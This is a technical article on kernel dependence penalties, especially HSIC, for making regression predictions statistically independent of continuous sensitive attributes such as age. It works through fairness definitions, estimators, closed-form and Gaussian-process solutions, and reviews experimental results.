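# Kernel dependence penalties for fairness with continuous sensitive attributes

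## Fairness as statistical independence and how kernels measure it

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies how to keep predictions about people from depending on sensitive attributes such as sex, ethnicity or age. Most methods assume that the attribute sorts people into a handful of groups. Kernel dependence penalties suit attributes that are numbers, such as a person's age or the share of a neighbourhood's residents who belong to one ethnic group. With these penalties, training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus a term that grows with the statistical dependence between the predictions and the attribute. This term comes from kernel methods, which work with similarities between data points instead of the points themselves.

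Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome to predict, S for the sensitive attribute, and f(X) or Ŷ for the prediction.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting S from the inputs is not enough, because other inputs carry much of the same information. A lender that ignores race but uses addresses can still treat people of different races differently if they live in different places. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) calls this the red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods.

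They illustrate it with Calders and Verwer's analysis of census records, in which the task was to predict whether a person's income was high or low. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. A naive Bayes classifier (a simple model that treats the inputs as unrelated to each other within each class) widened the gap in its predictions to about 34 points when sex was among its inputs, and still widened it to 28 points when sex was left out. Kamishima and colleagues attribute this exaggeration to classifiers discarding rare patterns, since women with high incomes were a small minority of the records.

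They also give a two-line model that isolates the mechanism. Let Y = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of each other and of X. Once X is known, S adds nothing to the prediction of Y, so the best prediction is f(X) = X. But S also depends on X, so this prediction is correlated with S. If X has variance 1 and ε₂ has variance 1/4, the correlation is about 0.89.

Deletion can also hurt accuracy. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, connect deletion to omitted variable bias. The model loses an informative input, while correlated inputs still carry information about the attribute. They show this with a synthetic data set in which S affects a second input, so a model without access to S still receives much of the information in S.

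### Three definitions of a fair prediction

If removing the sensitive attribute S from the inputs does not ensure fairness, the requirement has to apply to the output. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the prediction Ŷ to be statistically independent of S, so the whole distribution of predictions must be the same at every value of S. For a yes/no decision and two groups, this means equal acceptance rates, which an auditor can check by counting.

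Counting the people accepted at each value of S does not give a useful acceptance rate when S is continuous. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, explain that a training set contains at most one person at each exact value of a continuous attribute, so an acceptance rate "at age 41.37" would be the decision for a single person. The common solution is to divide the attribute into bins, but there is no obvious way to choose them, and Kong and colleagues warn that the choice can change the results considerably. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, add that even race, the standard example of a category, is often supplied as a percentage of a community's population and then converted into categories.

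Independence is a good requirement for any kind of S. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) writes it for a yes/no decision as P(Ŷ = 1 | S) = P(Ŷ = 1), where S can be continuous or discrete. But counting outcomes at each value of S requires several people with the same value, so a continuous attribute needs a different way of estimating dependence.

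Parity in expectation is a weaker requirement, met whenever the average prediction, E[f(X) | S = s], is the same for every s. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, use predicted income to point out that two groups can have the same mean but different variances. Suppose a model's predictions for men and women follow bell curves that both average 40,000 euros, with a standard deviation of 5,000 for one sex and 15,000 for the other, and the two groups are equally large. Parity in expectation holds exactly, but the top tenth of predictions begins at about 52,900 euros, and roughly 97% of the people above that line belong to the group with the wider spread. A bank that reserved its best terms for the top tenth would offer them to almost nobody from the other group. The same thing can happen with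 a numeric attribute, if predictions spread out as age rises while their average stays the same.

Generalised demographic parity is one measure of violations of parity in expectation. It is the absolute gap between the average prediction at each value of S and the overall average, averaged over the population. It does not measure how the spread of predictions varies with S.

Equalised odds requires independence of Ŷ and S among people with the same true outcome Y. For a yes/no decision, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Predictions may differ with S, but only as far as outcomes do, so equalised odds can conflict with demographic parity. With two groups and a yes/no outcome, del Barrio and colleagues show that a classifier satisfying equalised odds has a gap in predicted rates equal to the gap in actual rates multiplied by the difference between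 its true and false positive rates. With the census gap of 0.19, a classifier that flags 80% of people with high incomes and 10% of the rest would have predicted rates that differ by 0.19 × 0.7, or about 0.13. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal actual rates or if the classifier is useless because its true and false positive rates are the same.

The two criteria can conflict when the outcome is numeric, but they don't have to, so their review goes too far in stating the conflict for every kind of outcome. For example, let Y record the results of two independent coin tosses, so that it has four possible values, and let Ŷ be the first toss and S the second. Then Y depends on S and Ŷ depends on Y, yet both criteria hold.

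The choice of criterion depends a good deal on whether one trusts the recorded outcome Y. Equalised odds uses Y as the standard, and del Barrio and colleagues recommend it where ground truth is available. Li and colleagues assume that historical bias has corrupted the targets, so they aim for parity.

### The penalised objective

Exact independence is rarely worth its price in accuracy, so most methods trade the two off. The general form is

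$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(f) \;+\; \eta\, I\big(f(X), S\big).$$

Here n is the sample size and V is the loss on one person, for example the squared error. Ω measures the complexity of f, and the ridge weight λ controls how strongly the procedure discourages complicated functions that fit noise. I measures the dependence between prediction and attribute, and the fairness weight η sets how much reducing that dependence counts relative to accuracy. When η = 0, the result is the ordinary model. A constant prediction always has a dependence penalty of zero, so the loss term must keep the model informative. If the recorded outcomes are themselves biased, as Li and colleagues suppose, some of the accuracy lost to the penalty is accuracy at reproducing the bias.

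This objective goes back to Kamishima and colleagues, who added a fairness term to logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes. Their I was an estimate of the mutual information between prediction and attribute,

$$\sum_{y,s} \hat P(y,s)\,\ln\frac{\hat P(y,s)}{\hat P(y)\,\hat P(s)},$$

which compares how often each combination of y and s occurs with how often it would occur under independence. To estimate the distribution of predictions at a value s, they averaged the model's output over all training records that share that value.

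This works well when the attribute is sex. When it is age in days, each record has a unique value, so the average at that value is just that record's own prediction. The penalty then measures how much predictions vary overall, and minimising it pushes everyone's prediction towards the same value, even if the differences are unrelated to S. The method was designed for discrete attributes, and its estimator requires them.

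Pérez-Suay and colleagues kept the objective but replaced mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which does not require repeated values of S. They also chose HSIC because it handles several sensitive attributes at once and, with squared loss, gives a closed-form solution. Both measures remain in use. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, builds a newer mutual information penalty modeled on Kamishima's, and *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) includes HSIC among its unfairness measures.

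### From covariance to HSIC

The simplest measure of dependence is the covariance, Cov(Ŷ, S) = E[ŶS] − E[Ŷ]E[S]. It detects linear relationships but can miss others entirely. Suppose S takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and Ŷ = S². S could be rescaled age, with the model giving high scores to the young and the old and low scores to people in between. S completely determines Ŷ, but the covariance is 0 because E[ŶS] = E[S³] = 0 and E[S] = 0.

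Transforming the variables first fixes this. The covariance between Ŷ and S² is the variance of S², which is 2/3 − (2/3)² = 2/9. More generally, Ŷ and S are independent if Cov(g(Ŷ), h(S)) is zero for every pair of bounded functions g and h. To see why, let g be 1 when Ŷ falls in a range A and 0 otherwise, and define h the same way for S and a range B. The covariance is then P(Ŷ in A and S in B) − P(Ŷ in A)P(S in B), and Ŷ and S are independent exactly when this difference is zero for all ranges A and B.

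Nobody can try every pair of functions one at a time. Kernels make it possible to treat a very large collection of them in one calculation. A kernel is a function m(a, b) that scores the similarity of two values and that one can write as an inner product of features, m(a, b) = ⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩. The linear kernel is m(a, b) = ab, whose only feature is the value itself. The Gaussian kernel is

$$m(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

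where σ is the width. It equals 1 when the two values coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and its features are infinite in number.

Each kernel m defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The space contains weighted sums of the curves m(·, a), each centred at some point a, and the limits of such sums. For the Gaussian kernel, the curves are bell-shaped. The space has an inner product that satisfies ⟨g, m(·, a)⟩ = g(a) for every function g in it, so evaluating a function at a point is the same as taking an inner product. It also has a norm, which measures a function's size. This is needed because multiplying g by a constant scales its covariance with other functions.

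Now put a kernel m on the predictions and a kernel l on the attribute. The cross-covariance operator Σ is the linear map between the two function spaces that satisfies

$$\langle g, \Sigma h\rangle = \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(\hat Y),\, h(S)\big)$$

for every g in the first space and every h in the second. All the covariances are thus in one object. If both kernels are linear, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes, the operator is just the ordinary cross-covariance matrix.

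HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of Σ. It equals the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of functions, one from an orthonormal basis of each space. For the three-point example, we can use the linear kernel on Ŷ and the kernel l(s, t) = st + s²t² on S, which has features (s, s²). Σ then has two entries, Cov(Ŷ, S) = 0 and Cov(Ŷ, S²) = 2/9, so HSIC = 0² + (2/9)² = 4/81, or about 0.049.

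Some works, including *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026), define HSIC as the norm without the square. Fairness penalties use the squared version. Both can also be interpreted in terms of a distance between distributions. A kernel m maps a probability distribution to a single function, the average of m(·, a) over draws of a, and the distance between two such functions is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared version of HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of Ŷ and S and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent but had the same individual distributions.

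### The estimator, and what a value of zero means

With n people in the sample, the estimator that Li and colleagues use is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(MHLH).$$

M is the n × n matrix of similarities between predictions, with entries m(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)). L is the matrix of similarities between attribute values, with entries l(sᵢ, sⱼ). H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the centring matrix, where I is the identity and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides makes each of its rows and columns sum to zero. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. Centring both similarity matrices, multiplying them entry by entry, and averaging over all n² pairs gives the same value. The result is large when people who are close in age also tend to have similar predictions. Two people aged 41.37 and 41.52 count as a nearly matching pair without any binning of ages.

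For the three-point example with Gaussian kernels of width 1 on both variables, the predictions are 1, 0, 1 and the matrices are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.607&1\\0.607&1&0.607\\1&0.607&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.607&0.135\\0.607&1&0.607\\0.135&0.607&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Centring M gives

$$HMH \approx 0.0874\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this entry by entry with L and summing the products gives about 0.124, and dividing by n² = 9 gives about 0.0138. Only one of the two matrices needs to be centred, because applying H twice is the same as applying it once. Since the three values are equally likely and make up the whole population, the result is also the exact HSIC for these kernels.

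The estimator is a squared length and cannot be negative, so in a finite sample it comes out somewhat above zero even when the variables are independent. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) mentions a different way of centring that removes this bias when the observations are independent of each other. The error in the unsquared norm shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues proved that no estimator can improve on that rate in general.

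A population value of zero guarantees independence only with some kernels. A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same average function. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2017) lists others that are, including the Laplacian and Matérn kernels. The linear kernel is not characteristic, because its average function records only the mean, which many different distributions share.

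If the kernels on Ŷ and S are both characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when Ŷ and S are independent, which is demographic parity. Earlier results required the stronger condition that the product of the two kernels be characteristic for pairs of values. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, used a theorem of Lyons to show that each kernel only needs to be characteristic on its own variable. Diz-Castro and colleagues have since extended this to very general kinds of data.

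They also treat the mixed case, with a linear kernel on Ŷ and a characteristic kernel on S. HSIC is then zero exactly when E[Ŷ | S] is constant, which is parity in expectation. In the income example above, where the means are equal but the spreads differ, this penalty would be zero and training would leave the disparity at the top untouched, while a Gaussian kernel on the predictions would give a positive value. The choice of kernel on Ŷ is therefore also a choice of fairness definition. Li and colleagues nevertheless use the linear kernel in their main method because it is convenient. The estimator becomes fᵀHLHf/n², where f is the vector of predictions, and this is easy to minimise because it is quadratic in f.

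To handle several attributes, such as age and income, one can stack them into a vector and put a single Gaussian kernel on it. Penalising each attribute separately would be weaker, since a prediction can be independent of age and of income but still depend on the two in combination. Plain HSIC does not account for the true outcome Y, so equalised odds requires covariances conditional on Y.

A small positive HSIC is much harder to interpret than zero. Li and colleagues caution that the kernel and its parameters strongly affect the size of HSIC, as the three-point example shows. With width 0.5 on both variables the value is about 0.105, with width 1 it is 0.0138, and with width 2 it is about 0.0004, which is a difference of more than two hundredfold for the same dependence. A fairness weight η is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kernel widths. If the width on the predictions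 is far too large, the penalty can be tiny even when Ŷ is a function of S.

HSIC also does not show who is at a disadvantage. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) raises this objection to dependence scores for continuous attributes in general, and argues that it matters for legal rules that forbid disadvantaging specific groups. If the predictions in the example are Ŷ = 1 − S² instead of Ŷ = S², the people in the middle receive the high scores. Every distance between predictions stays the same, so HSIC with Gaussian kernels of width 1 is again 0.0138.

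## Kernel ridge regression with an HSIC penalty

Pérez-Suay and colleagues were the first to use HSIC as a fairness penalty in regression, and Li and colleagues credit them with the first treatment of demographic parity for numeric outcomes. They started with kernel ridge regression, a standard method that fits a curved function by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on complexity. The method is attractive because solving one system of linear equations gives the best function. With a suitable choice of kernels, this remains true when the fairness penalty is added.

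### The closed-form solution

Let k be a kernel on the inputs, and K the n × n matrix of similarities k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The loss and the fairness penalty depend on f only through its values at the training points, and the complexity penalty discourages anything beyond what those values require. A standard result, the representer theorem, then guarantees that the best f is a weighted sum of kernel curves centred at the training points,

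$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i).$$

The n predictions are f = Kα, and the squared norm of the function is αᵀKα. With a linear kernel on the predictions, the HSIC estimate is fᵀHLHf/n², so the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert y - K\alpha\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\alpha^\top K\alpha + \frac{\eta}{n^2}\,\alpha^\top K\,HLH\,K\alpha.$$

Every term is at most quadratic in α. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by n/2 gives

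$$K\left[\left(K + \lambda I + \tfrac{\eta}{n}HLH\,K\right)\alpha - y\right] = 0,$$

which holds when

$$\alpha = \left(K + \lambda I + \tfrac{\eta}{n}HLH\,K\right)^{-1} y.$$

With η = 0, this is ordinary kernel ridge regression. The inverse exists whenever λ > 0 because the matrix equals λI + (I + (η/n)HLH)K, where the product in the second term has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λI makes them all positive. Predicting for a new person requires only that person's similarities to the training points, and not the sensitive attribute unless it is one of the inputs.

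The formula published by Pérez-Suay and colleagues uses μ for the fairness weight and has μ/n² where the formula above has η/n, which is equivalent to summing the squared errors instead of averaging them. The two formulas agree if μ = nη, so a fixed μ gives a weaker penalty as the sample grows.

The other difference is an error in the printed solution, which multiplies the two matrices in the wrong order, with K before the attribute matrix. A proof further down the same page has the right order. For example, if two people have different attribute values, K = diag(2, 1) and λ = 1, then under the correct formula both predictions approach 2(y₁ + y₂)/7 as η grows without limit. Under the reversed order, the first person's prediction approaches twice the second's, so some dependence remains however large the penalty is.

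### What the linear kernel leaves out

The closed form requires a linear kernel on the predictions. Replacing it with a Gaussian kernel would make the similarity matrix M a nonlinear function of α, and the objective would no longer be quadratic. Minimising it would then require an iterative method, which might stop at a local minimum.

As the previous section explained, a linear kernel on Ŷ enforces only parity in expectation. The kernel version, which Pérez-Suay and colleagues introduce as an extension to "higher-order dependencies", therefore captures them only in the attribute S. In the three-point example, where S is −1, 0 or 1 and Ŷ = S², linear kernels on both variables give a penalty of zero. Replacing the kernel on S with a Gaussian of width 1 gives about 0.0175, so the penalty now detects that the average prediction is lower at S = 0. With any kernel on S, the population penalty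 still does not respond to differences in spread alone, like those in the earlier income example.

Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) argues that parity in expectation is often what people want. In credit scoring or job recommendation, for example, one may want average scores or recommended salaries to be comparable across demographic profiles without requiring identical distributions. Full independence also constrains the spread and the tails, which can reduce accuracy for no benefit. The paper lists Fair Kernel Learning among the methods that aim at full independence. This fits poorly with its own observation that the kernel on the predictions stays linear in both the nonlinear formulas and the released code.

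Even for average predictions, the HSIC penalty is weaker when the pattern varies quickly with S. Suppose average predictions rise and fall with age in a regular wave, and the Gaussian kernel on age has a width of 10 years. Ignoring the ends of the age range, the penalty is about 80 times smaller for a wave that repeats every 20 years than for one of the same height that repeats every 60 years. Petrulionyte and colleagues instead penalise the variance of the average prediction across values of S, which is the same for both waves. The HSIC penalty works best against broad trends, which are probably the more common worry with age.

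### How the penalty changes the weights

Li and colleagues show what the penalty does to a linear model. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and only one of them has a nonzero covariance σ with S. Write b for the weight that this feature would have in ordinary regression. With a linear kernel on S and a negligible ridge weight, its part of the objective is (β − b)² + ησ²β², and the minimum is at

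$$\beta = \frac{b}{1 + \eta\sigma^2}.$$

If a feature's covariance is 0.5, its weight falls to half its ordinary value at η = 4, to a quarter at η = 12 and to about 4% at η = 100. A feature with covariance 0 keeps its full weight at every η. The penalty therefore shrinks only the features that carry information about S, whereas a larger ridge weight λ would shrink every feature.

Features in real data are correlated, and the penalty can then increase the magnitude of some weights. Take the model from the previous section, Y = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂, with variance 1 for X and 1/4 for ε₂, and set η = 12. If X is the only input, the best linear prediction is X/13. Its covariance with S is 0.077, and its mean squared distance from the ideal prediction, X, is 0.85. If S is also an input, the best prediction is X − 0.75S. The covariance falls to 0.0625 and the squared distance to 0.70, so including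 S makes the model both fairer and more accurate.

The negative weight on S cancels much of the information about S in X. Without S among the inputs, the model can reduce the dependence only by shrinking the weight on X, which also discards useful information. This is Pérez-Suay and colleagues' main argument for keeping the attribute in the model. However, the model then requires S for every new person, and two people with the same X get different predictions if their S differs. People who object to any use of the attribute will not accept this, even if the predictions are almost uncorrelated with it.

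### A bound on the weights

Pérez-Suay and colleagues state as a lemma that the weights α of the fair model obey the same upper bound as those of ordinary kernel ridge regression. The bound is the norm of (K + λI)⁻¹ times the norm of y, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They argue that adding the fairness term makes the matrix larger, and so its inverse smaller. This ordering applies to symmetric matrices, but the product HLH K is generally not symmetric.

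The lemma is in fact false. Let K = vvᵀ and HLH = wwᵀ, with v = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1)/√2. Take λ = 0.01 and a factor of 10 in front of the fairness term. Then

$$K + \lambda I + 10\,HLH\,K = \begin{pmatrix}6.01 & 0\\ 5 & 0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{with inverse}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.166 & 0\\ -83.2 & 100\end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm of this inverse is about 130, or 1.30/λ. For ordinary ridge regression it is 1/λ = 100. The weights themselves can break the bound too: for y = (−0.64, 0.77), which has length 1, α has length 130. (A centred matrix for two people cannot have this w, but the same numbers arise with three people if v and w are coordinates in the plane orthogonal to the vector of ones.)

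The bound does hold for the weights on the features. Write Φ for the matrix whose rows are the features of each person, so that K = ΦΦᵀ and f = Φβ. The solution in this form, called the primal form, is

$$\beta = \left(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I + \tfrac{\eta}{n}\,\Phi^\top HLH\,\Phi\right)^{-1}\Phi^\top y.$$

The fairness term is now symmetric, and it has no negative eigenvalues because βᵀΦᵀHLHΦβ is n² times the HSIC estimate, which cannot be negative. Adding the term therefore cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix being inverted, so the norm of the inverse, which is one over that eigenvalue, cannot rise. The counterexample has a single feature, whose weight falls from y₁/1.01 to y₁/6.01. The large values of α lie in a direction that K maps to zero, so they do not affect the predictions.

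A shared upper bound is still a weak guarantee, since the fair weights can be larger than the ordinary ones. In the example with S among the inputs, ordinary regression gives X and S the weights (1, 0), which have length 1. The fair model gives them (1, −0.75), which have length 1.25. Both lengths are far below the shared bound, which is about 12 for that model.

### The original experiments

Pérez-Suay and colleagues first tested the method on the synthetic data mentioned in the previous section. They drew a sensitive variable s from a normal distribution with mean zero, computed a second variable a as log(s) plus noise, and set the outcome to s² + a² plus more noise. The procedure cannot be followed exactly as printed, because half the values of s are negative and have no real logarithm.

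They compared linear and kernel models, with and without s as an input, over a range of fairness weights, retuning the other settings for each weight. The kernel models generally did better than the linear ones. The fair kernel model that used s could match the HSIC of an ordinary kernel model trained without s, with about 30% lower prediction error. The linear models showed a similar but smaller gain. This agrees with the calculation above, in which including s as an input helps cancel its influence.

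The next test used the Adult data, census records in which the task is to predict whether a person's income is high. There are 32,561 training and 16,281 test records, with the 14 original attributes recoded as 123 yes/no features. Age, too, is split into bins. For tuning, the team drew 5,000 records to train on and 5,000 to validate on, and averaged all results over 25 repetitions.

They tuned the ridge weight and the width of the input kernel for accuracy alone. For the kernel on S, they then chose the width that gave the highest dependence between the model and the attribute, which is a sensible precaution because HSIC depends strongly on the width. They then tried 25 fairness weights μ between 10⁻⁷ and 10³. Unlike in the synthetic test, they did not retune the model as the fairness weight changed, so the reported trade-offs may be somewhat worse than the best available.

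The test was run once with gender as the sensitive attribute and once with gender and race together. Pérez-Suay and colleagues plot the gender results for classification errors from 14% to 28% and HSIC values from 1 down to 10⁻⁵. They report that the kernel model reached a low error while being "virtually independent" of the attributes, and that including the attributes as inputs helped the kernel model but made almost no difference to the linear one. Roughly a quarter of the people in these data have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everybody is wrong about 25% of the time, and points on the plot with a higher error than that are of no practical use.

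The low HSIC values also need careful interpretation. The method treats the yes/no outcome as a number, penalises the resulting scores and then converts them into decisions. Scores with equal averages can still lead to unequal decisions, as happened with the top tenth of predictions in the earlier income example.

Their last regression experiment used a 1987 survey of 1,473 married women in Indonesia to predict whether a woman used contraception. They trained on 500 records, validated on 500 and tested on 473, again with 25 repetitions. They protected one attribute at a time: the wife's education, the husband's education, the number of children ever born, or exposure to media. The kernel model beat the linear one on both error and fairness throughout, and removing the attribute from the inputs made results worse. They report that reaching any desired level of fairness raised classification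 error by 2–5%, presumably in percentage points, since the plotted errors run from about 30% to 42%.

These experiments provide little evidence about continuous attributes. Gender has two values, and for such an attribute every kernel on S gives the same penalty up to a constant factor, so a nonlinear kernel on S has no advantage over a linear one. The attribute closest to numeric in the real data is the number of children. Fairness is also measured by HSIC, which the training minimises, and a model can score well on HSIC without scoring well on other fairness measures.

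### Later tests

Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) later used the method as a baseline in *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS*. They compared it with their own exact method, which allows only functions that satisfy parity in expectation, on one synthetic and three real data sets, each with a single binary sensitive attribute. At fixed fairness weights of 10 and 1,000, the penalty enforced parity less well than the exact method. But when they varied the weight from 0 to a million, the penalty's trade-off curve coincided with the exact method's. The penalty could therefore produce equally good models, but it was difficult to know which weight to choose.

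The curves coincide because, with a binary attribute, the penalty is a constant times the squared gap between two group averages. As η grows, the solution therefore moves in a straight line from the ordinary model to the best model with no gap. Wei and colleagues build their intermediate models by averaging the same two end points, so they solve only two regressions, while the penalty needs a new solution for each weight. The path is also straight in the earlier example with a linear kernel on S, where X − 0.75S lies fifteen sixteenths of the way from X to X − 0.8S, which has no covariance with S. With a Gaussian kernel on a numeric attribute, the penalty reduces many covariances at different rates, so the path is generally curved and can't be traced by averaging its end points.

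Störck and colleagues ran the test on numeric attributes that was missing in 2017. They predicted crime rates in US communities with the share of Black residents as the sensitive attribute, and incomes and commuting times in Montana with age as the sensitive attribute. They chose Montana because it is small. Kernel methods store an n × n matrix for a sample of size n, and the time to solve the equations grows with the cube of n, so a tenfold larger sample takes about a thousand times as long.

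They measured fairness by generalised demographic parity, by maximal correlation (the largest correlation obtainable by transforming each variable with any function), and by a pairwise version of equalised odds. None of these is the quantity that the HSIC penalty minimises. The results were as follows:

| Task | Sensitive attribute | Result for the HSIC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rate | Share of Black residents | Better than Störck and colleagues' own methods on maximal correlation when fairness was enforced strongly; much closer on the other measures |
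| Income | Age | Better than a neural network with a maximal-correlation penalty, even on maximal correlation; worse than their support vector method |
| Commuting time | Age | Most methods, even without any fairness term, did no better than predicting the average for everyone |

It also did better than the neural method that Kong and colleagues published in 2025. This is a strong result for a closed-form method from 2017, but Störck and colleagues warn that the results differ a lot between data sets, and they did not optimise the neural networks' design for each one.

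The good results on maximal correlation are somewhat surprising, because that measure responds to any kind of dependence, while the penalty responds only to differences in averages. Wei and colleagues similarly found that enforcing parity in expectation considerably reduced the differences between whole distributions. In these data, most of the dependence was probably in the averages, so the linear kernel missed little of it. There is no reason to expect similar results where the spread of predictions changes with S but the average does not.

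Petrulionyte and colleagues compared their method with several others, including an HSIC penalty, on a benchmark built from 21 data sets and on crime data with a ten-dimensional numeric attribute. They report trade-offs that match or improve on those of existing methods. However, they used the version of the penalty that is linear in S as well, so their comparison does not test the kernel version.

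Members of the original team also extended the approach to equalised odds in *Fair Kernel Regression Through Cross-Covariance Operators* (Perez-Suay, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023), which penalises the dependence between prediction and attribute that remains once the true outcome is known. Störck and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it requires the test data's outcomes, which are not available when making real predictions.

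### Fair dimensionality reduction

Fair Kernel Learning also contains a method for people who want to prepare data before knowing what they will predict. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many inputs by a few weighted combinations that retain as much of their variation as possible. Pérez-Suay and colleagues instead look for combinations that depend strongly on the inputs and weakly on S. For a vector of weights v, and with linear kernels, they maximise the ratio

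$$\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(Xv, X)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(Xv, S)} = \frac{v^\top C_{xx}C_{xx}^\top v}{v^\top C_{xs}C_{xs}^\top v},$$

where C_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs and C_xs the matrix of covariances between inputs and attribute. The maximum comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem,

$$C_{xx}C_{xx}^\top v = \tau\, C_{xs}C_{xs}^\top v,$$

in which the eigenvalue τ is the value of the ratio. Standard software solves such problems directly. A kernel version replaces the covariance matrices by centred similarity matrices and finds curved combinations.

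When S is a single number and the kernels are linear, any combination of inputs with zero covariance with S makes the denominator zero and the ratio infinite, even if it retains hardly any of the variation in the inputs. With ten inputs, these combinations form a nine-dimensional space, and the ratio does not distinguish between them. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix on the right-hand side solves this. A Gaussian kernel on a numeric attribute also helps, because few combinations then have exactly zero dependence.

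In a synthetic test, the team drew 1,000 points (a, b) along a noisy sine curve. The first component from ordinary PCA mixed both coordinates, while the fair method, with a as the sensitive variable, found a component that did not use a. They then reduced the Adult data in the same way and predicted each person's income by copying the label of the most similar training record. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the kernel version had a lower error than the alternatives. With gender and race together, its errors were similar to those of ordinary PCA, but the dependence was several orders of magnitude lower. The error axis in these plots runs from 20% to 30%, so some of the results are again no better than predicting a low income for everyone.

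Later work on fair PCA has had the same problem. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) includes a fair kernel PCA. In one test on the Adult data, two different classifiers trained on the resulting features both reached 75.11% accuracy with no gap in acceptance rates between groups, which is the result a classifier would produce if it gave everyone the same prediction.

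## A Gaussian-process version and a normalised penalty

The closed-form solution of Pérez-Suay and colleagues gives a single number for each person, with no measure of its uncertainty, and the user still has to choose the ridge weight and kernel widths. Li and colleagues, whose team includes Pérez-Suay, addressed both problems by rewriting the method as a Gaussian process. They also changed the penalty, because HSIC depends too heavily on the width of the kernel on S. Their paper first appeared in 2019, and an extended version with consistency results followed in *Pattern Recognition* in 2022.

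### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The values of a function drawn from it at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. If the input is age and the kernel is Gaussian with a width of 10 years, the values at 40 and 41 have a correlation of 0.995, while those at 20 and 70 are almost uncorrelated.

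This distribution is the prior, which describes the function before anyone has seen the outcomes. Regression then assumes that each outcome is the function's value plus independent normal noise with variance λ. Let k(x) be the vector of a new person's similarities to the training points. Given the outcomes y, the value f(x) again has a normal distribution, the posterior, with

$$\text{mean } k(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{variance } k(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x).$$

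The posterior mean is the kernel ridge prediction with ridge weight λ, so λ can stand for both the noise variance and the ridge weight. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace this equivalence to work from 1970. They also show that the posterior variance plus λ is the squared worst-case error of kernel ridge regression over all functions of norm 1, in a function space enlarged to include the noise. The error bars therefore have a worst-case interpretation that does not depend on believing the prior.

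### Building the penalty into the prior

At the training points, the logarithm of the prior density is −½fᵀK⁻¹f plus a constant, if K is invertible. The complexity penalty of ridge regression contains the same expression, because αᵀKα = fᵀK⁻¹f. With a linear kernel on the predictions, the HSIC penalty is also quadratic in f, so the two penalties combine into one:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} f^\top K^{-1} f + \frac{\eta}{n^2} f^\top HLH f = \frac{\lambda}{n} f^\top\left(K^{-1} + \delta\, HLH\right) f, \qquad \delta = \frac{\eta}{\lambda n}.$$

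The right-hand side is an ordinary ridge penalty for a Gaussian process whose function values have covariance

$$K_\delta = \left(K^{-1} + \delta\, HLH\right)^{-1}$$

instead of K. Adding the fairness penalty is therefore the same as changing the prior. The new density is the old one multiplied by exp(−(ηn/2λ) × HSIC) and rescaled, so functions that depend strongly on S become less probable before the model has seen any outcomes.

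For example, take the three people from earlier, with S equal to −1, 0 and 1, and let K be the identity matrix, so that their function values are unrelated under the original prior. With a linear kernel on S and δ = 2, the covariance becomes

$$K_\delta = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0 & 0.4\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$
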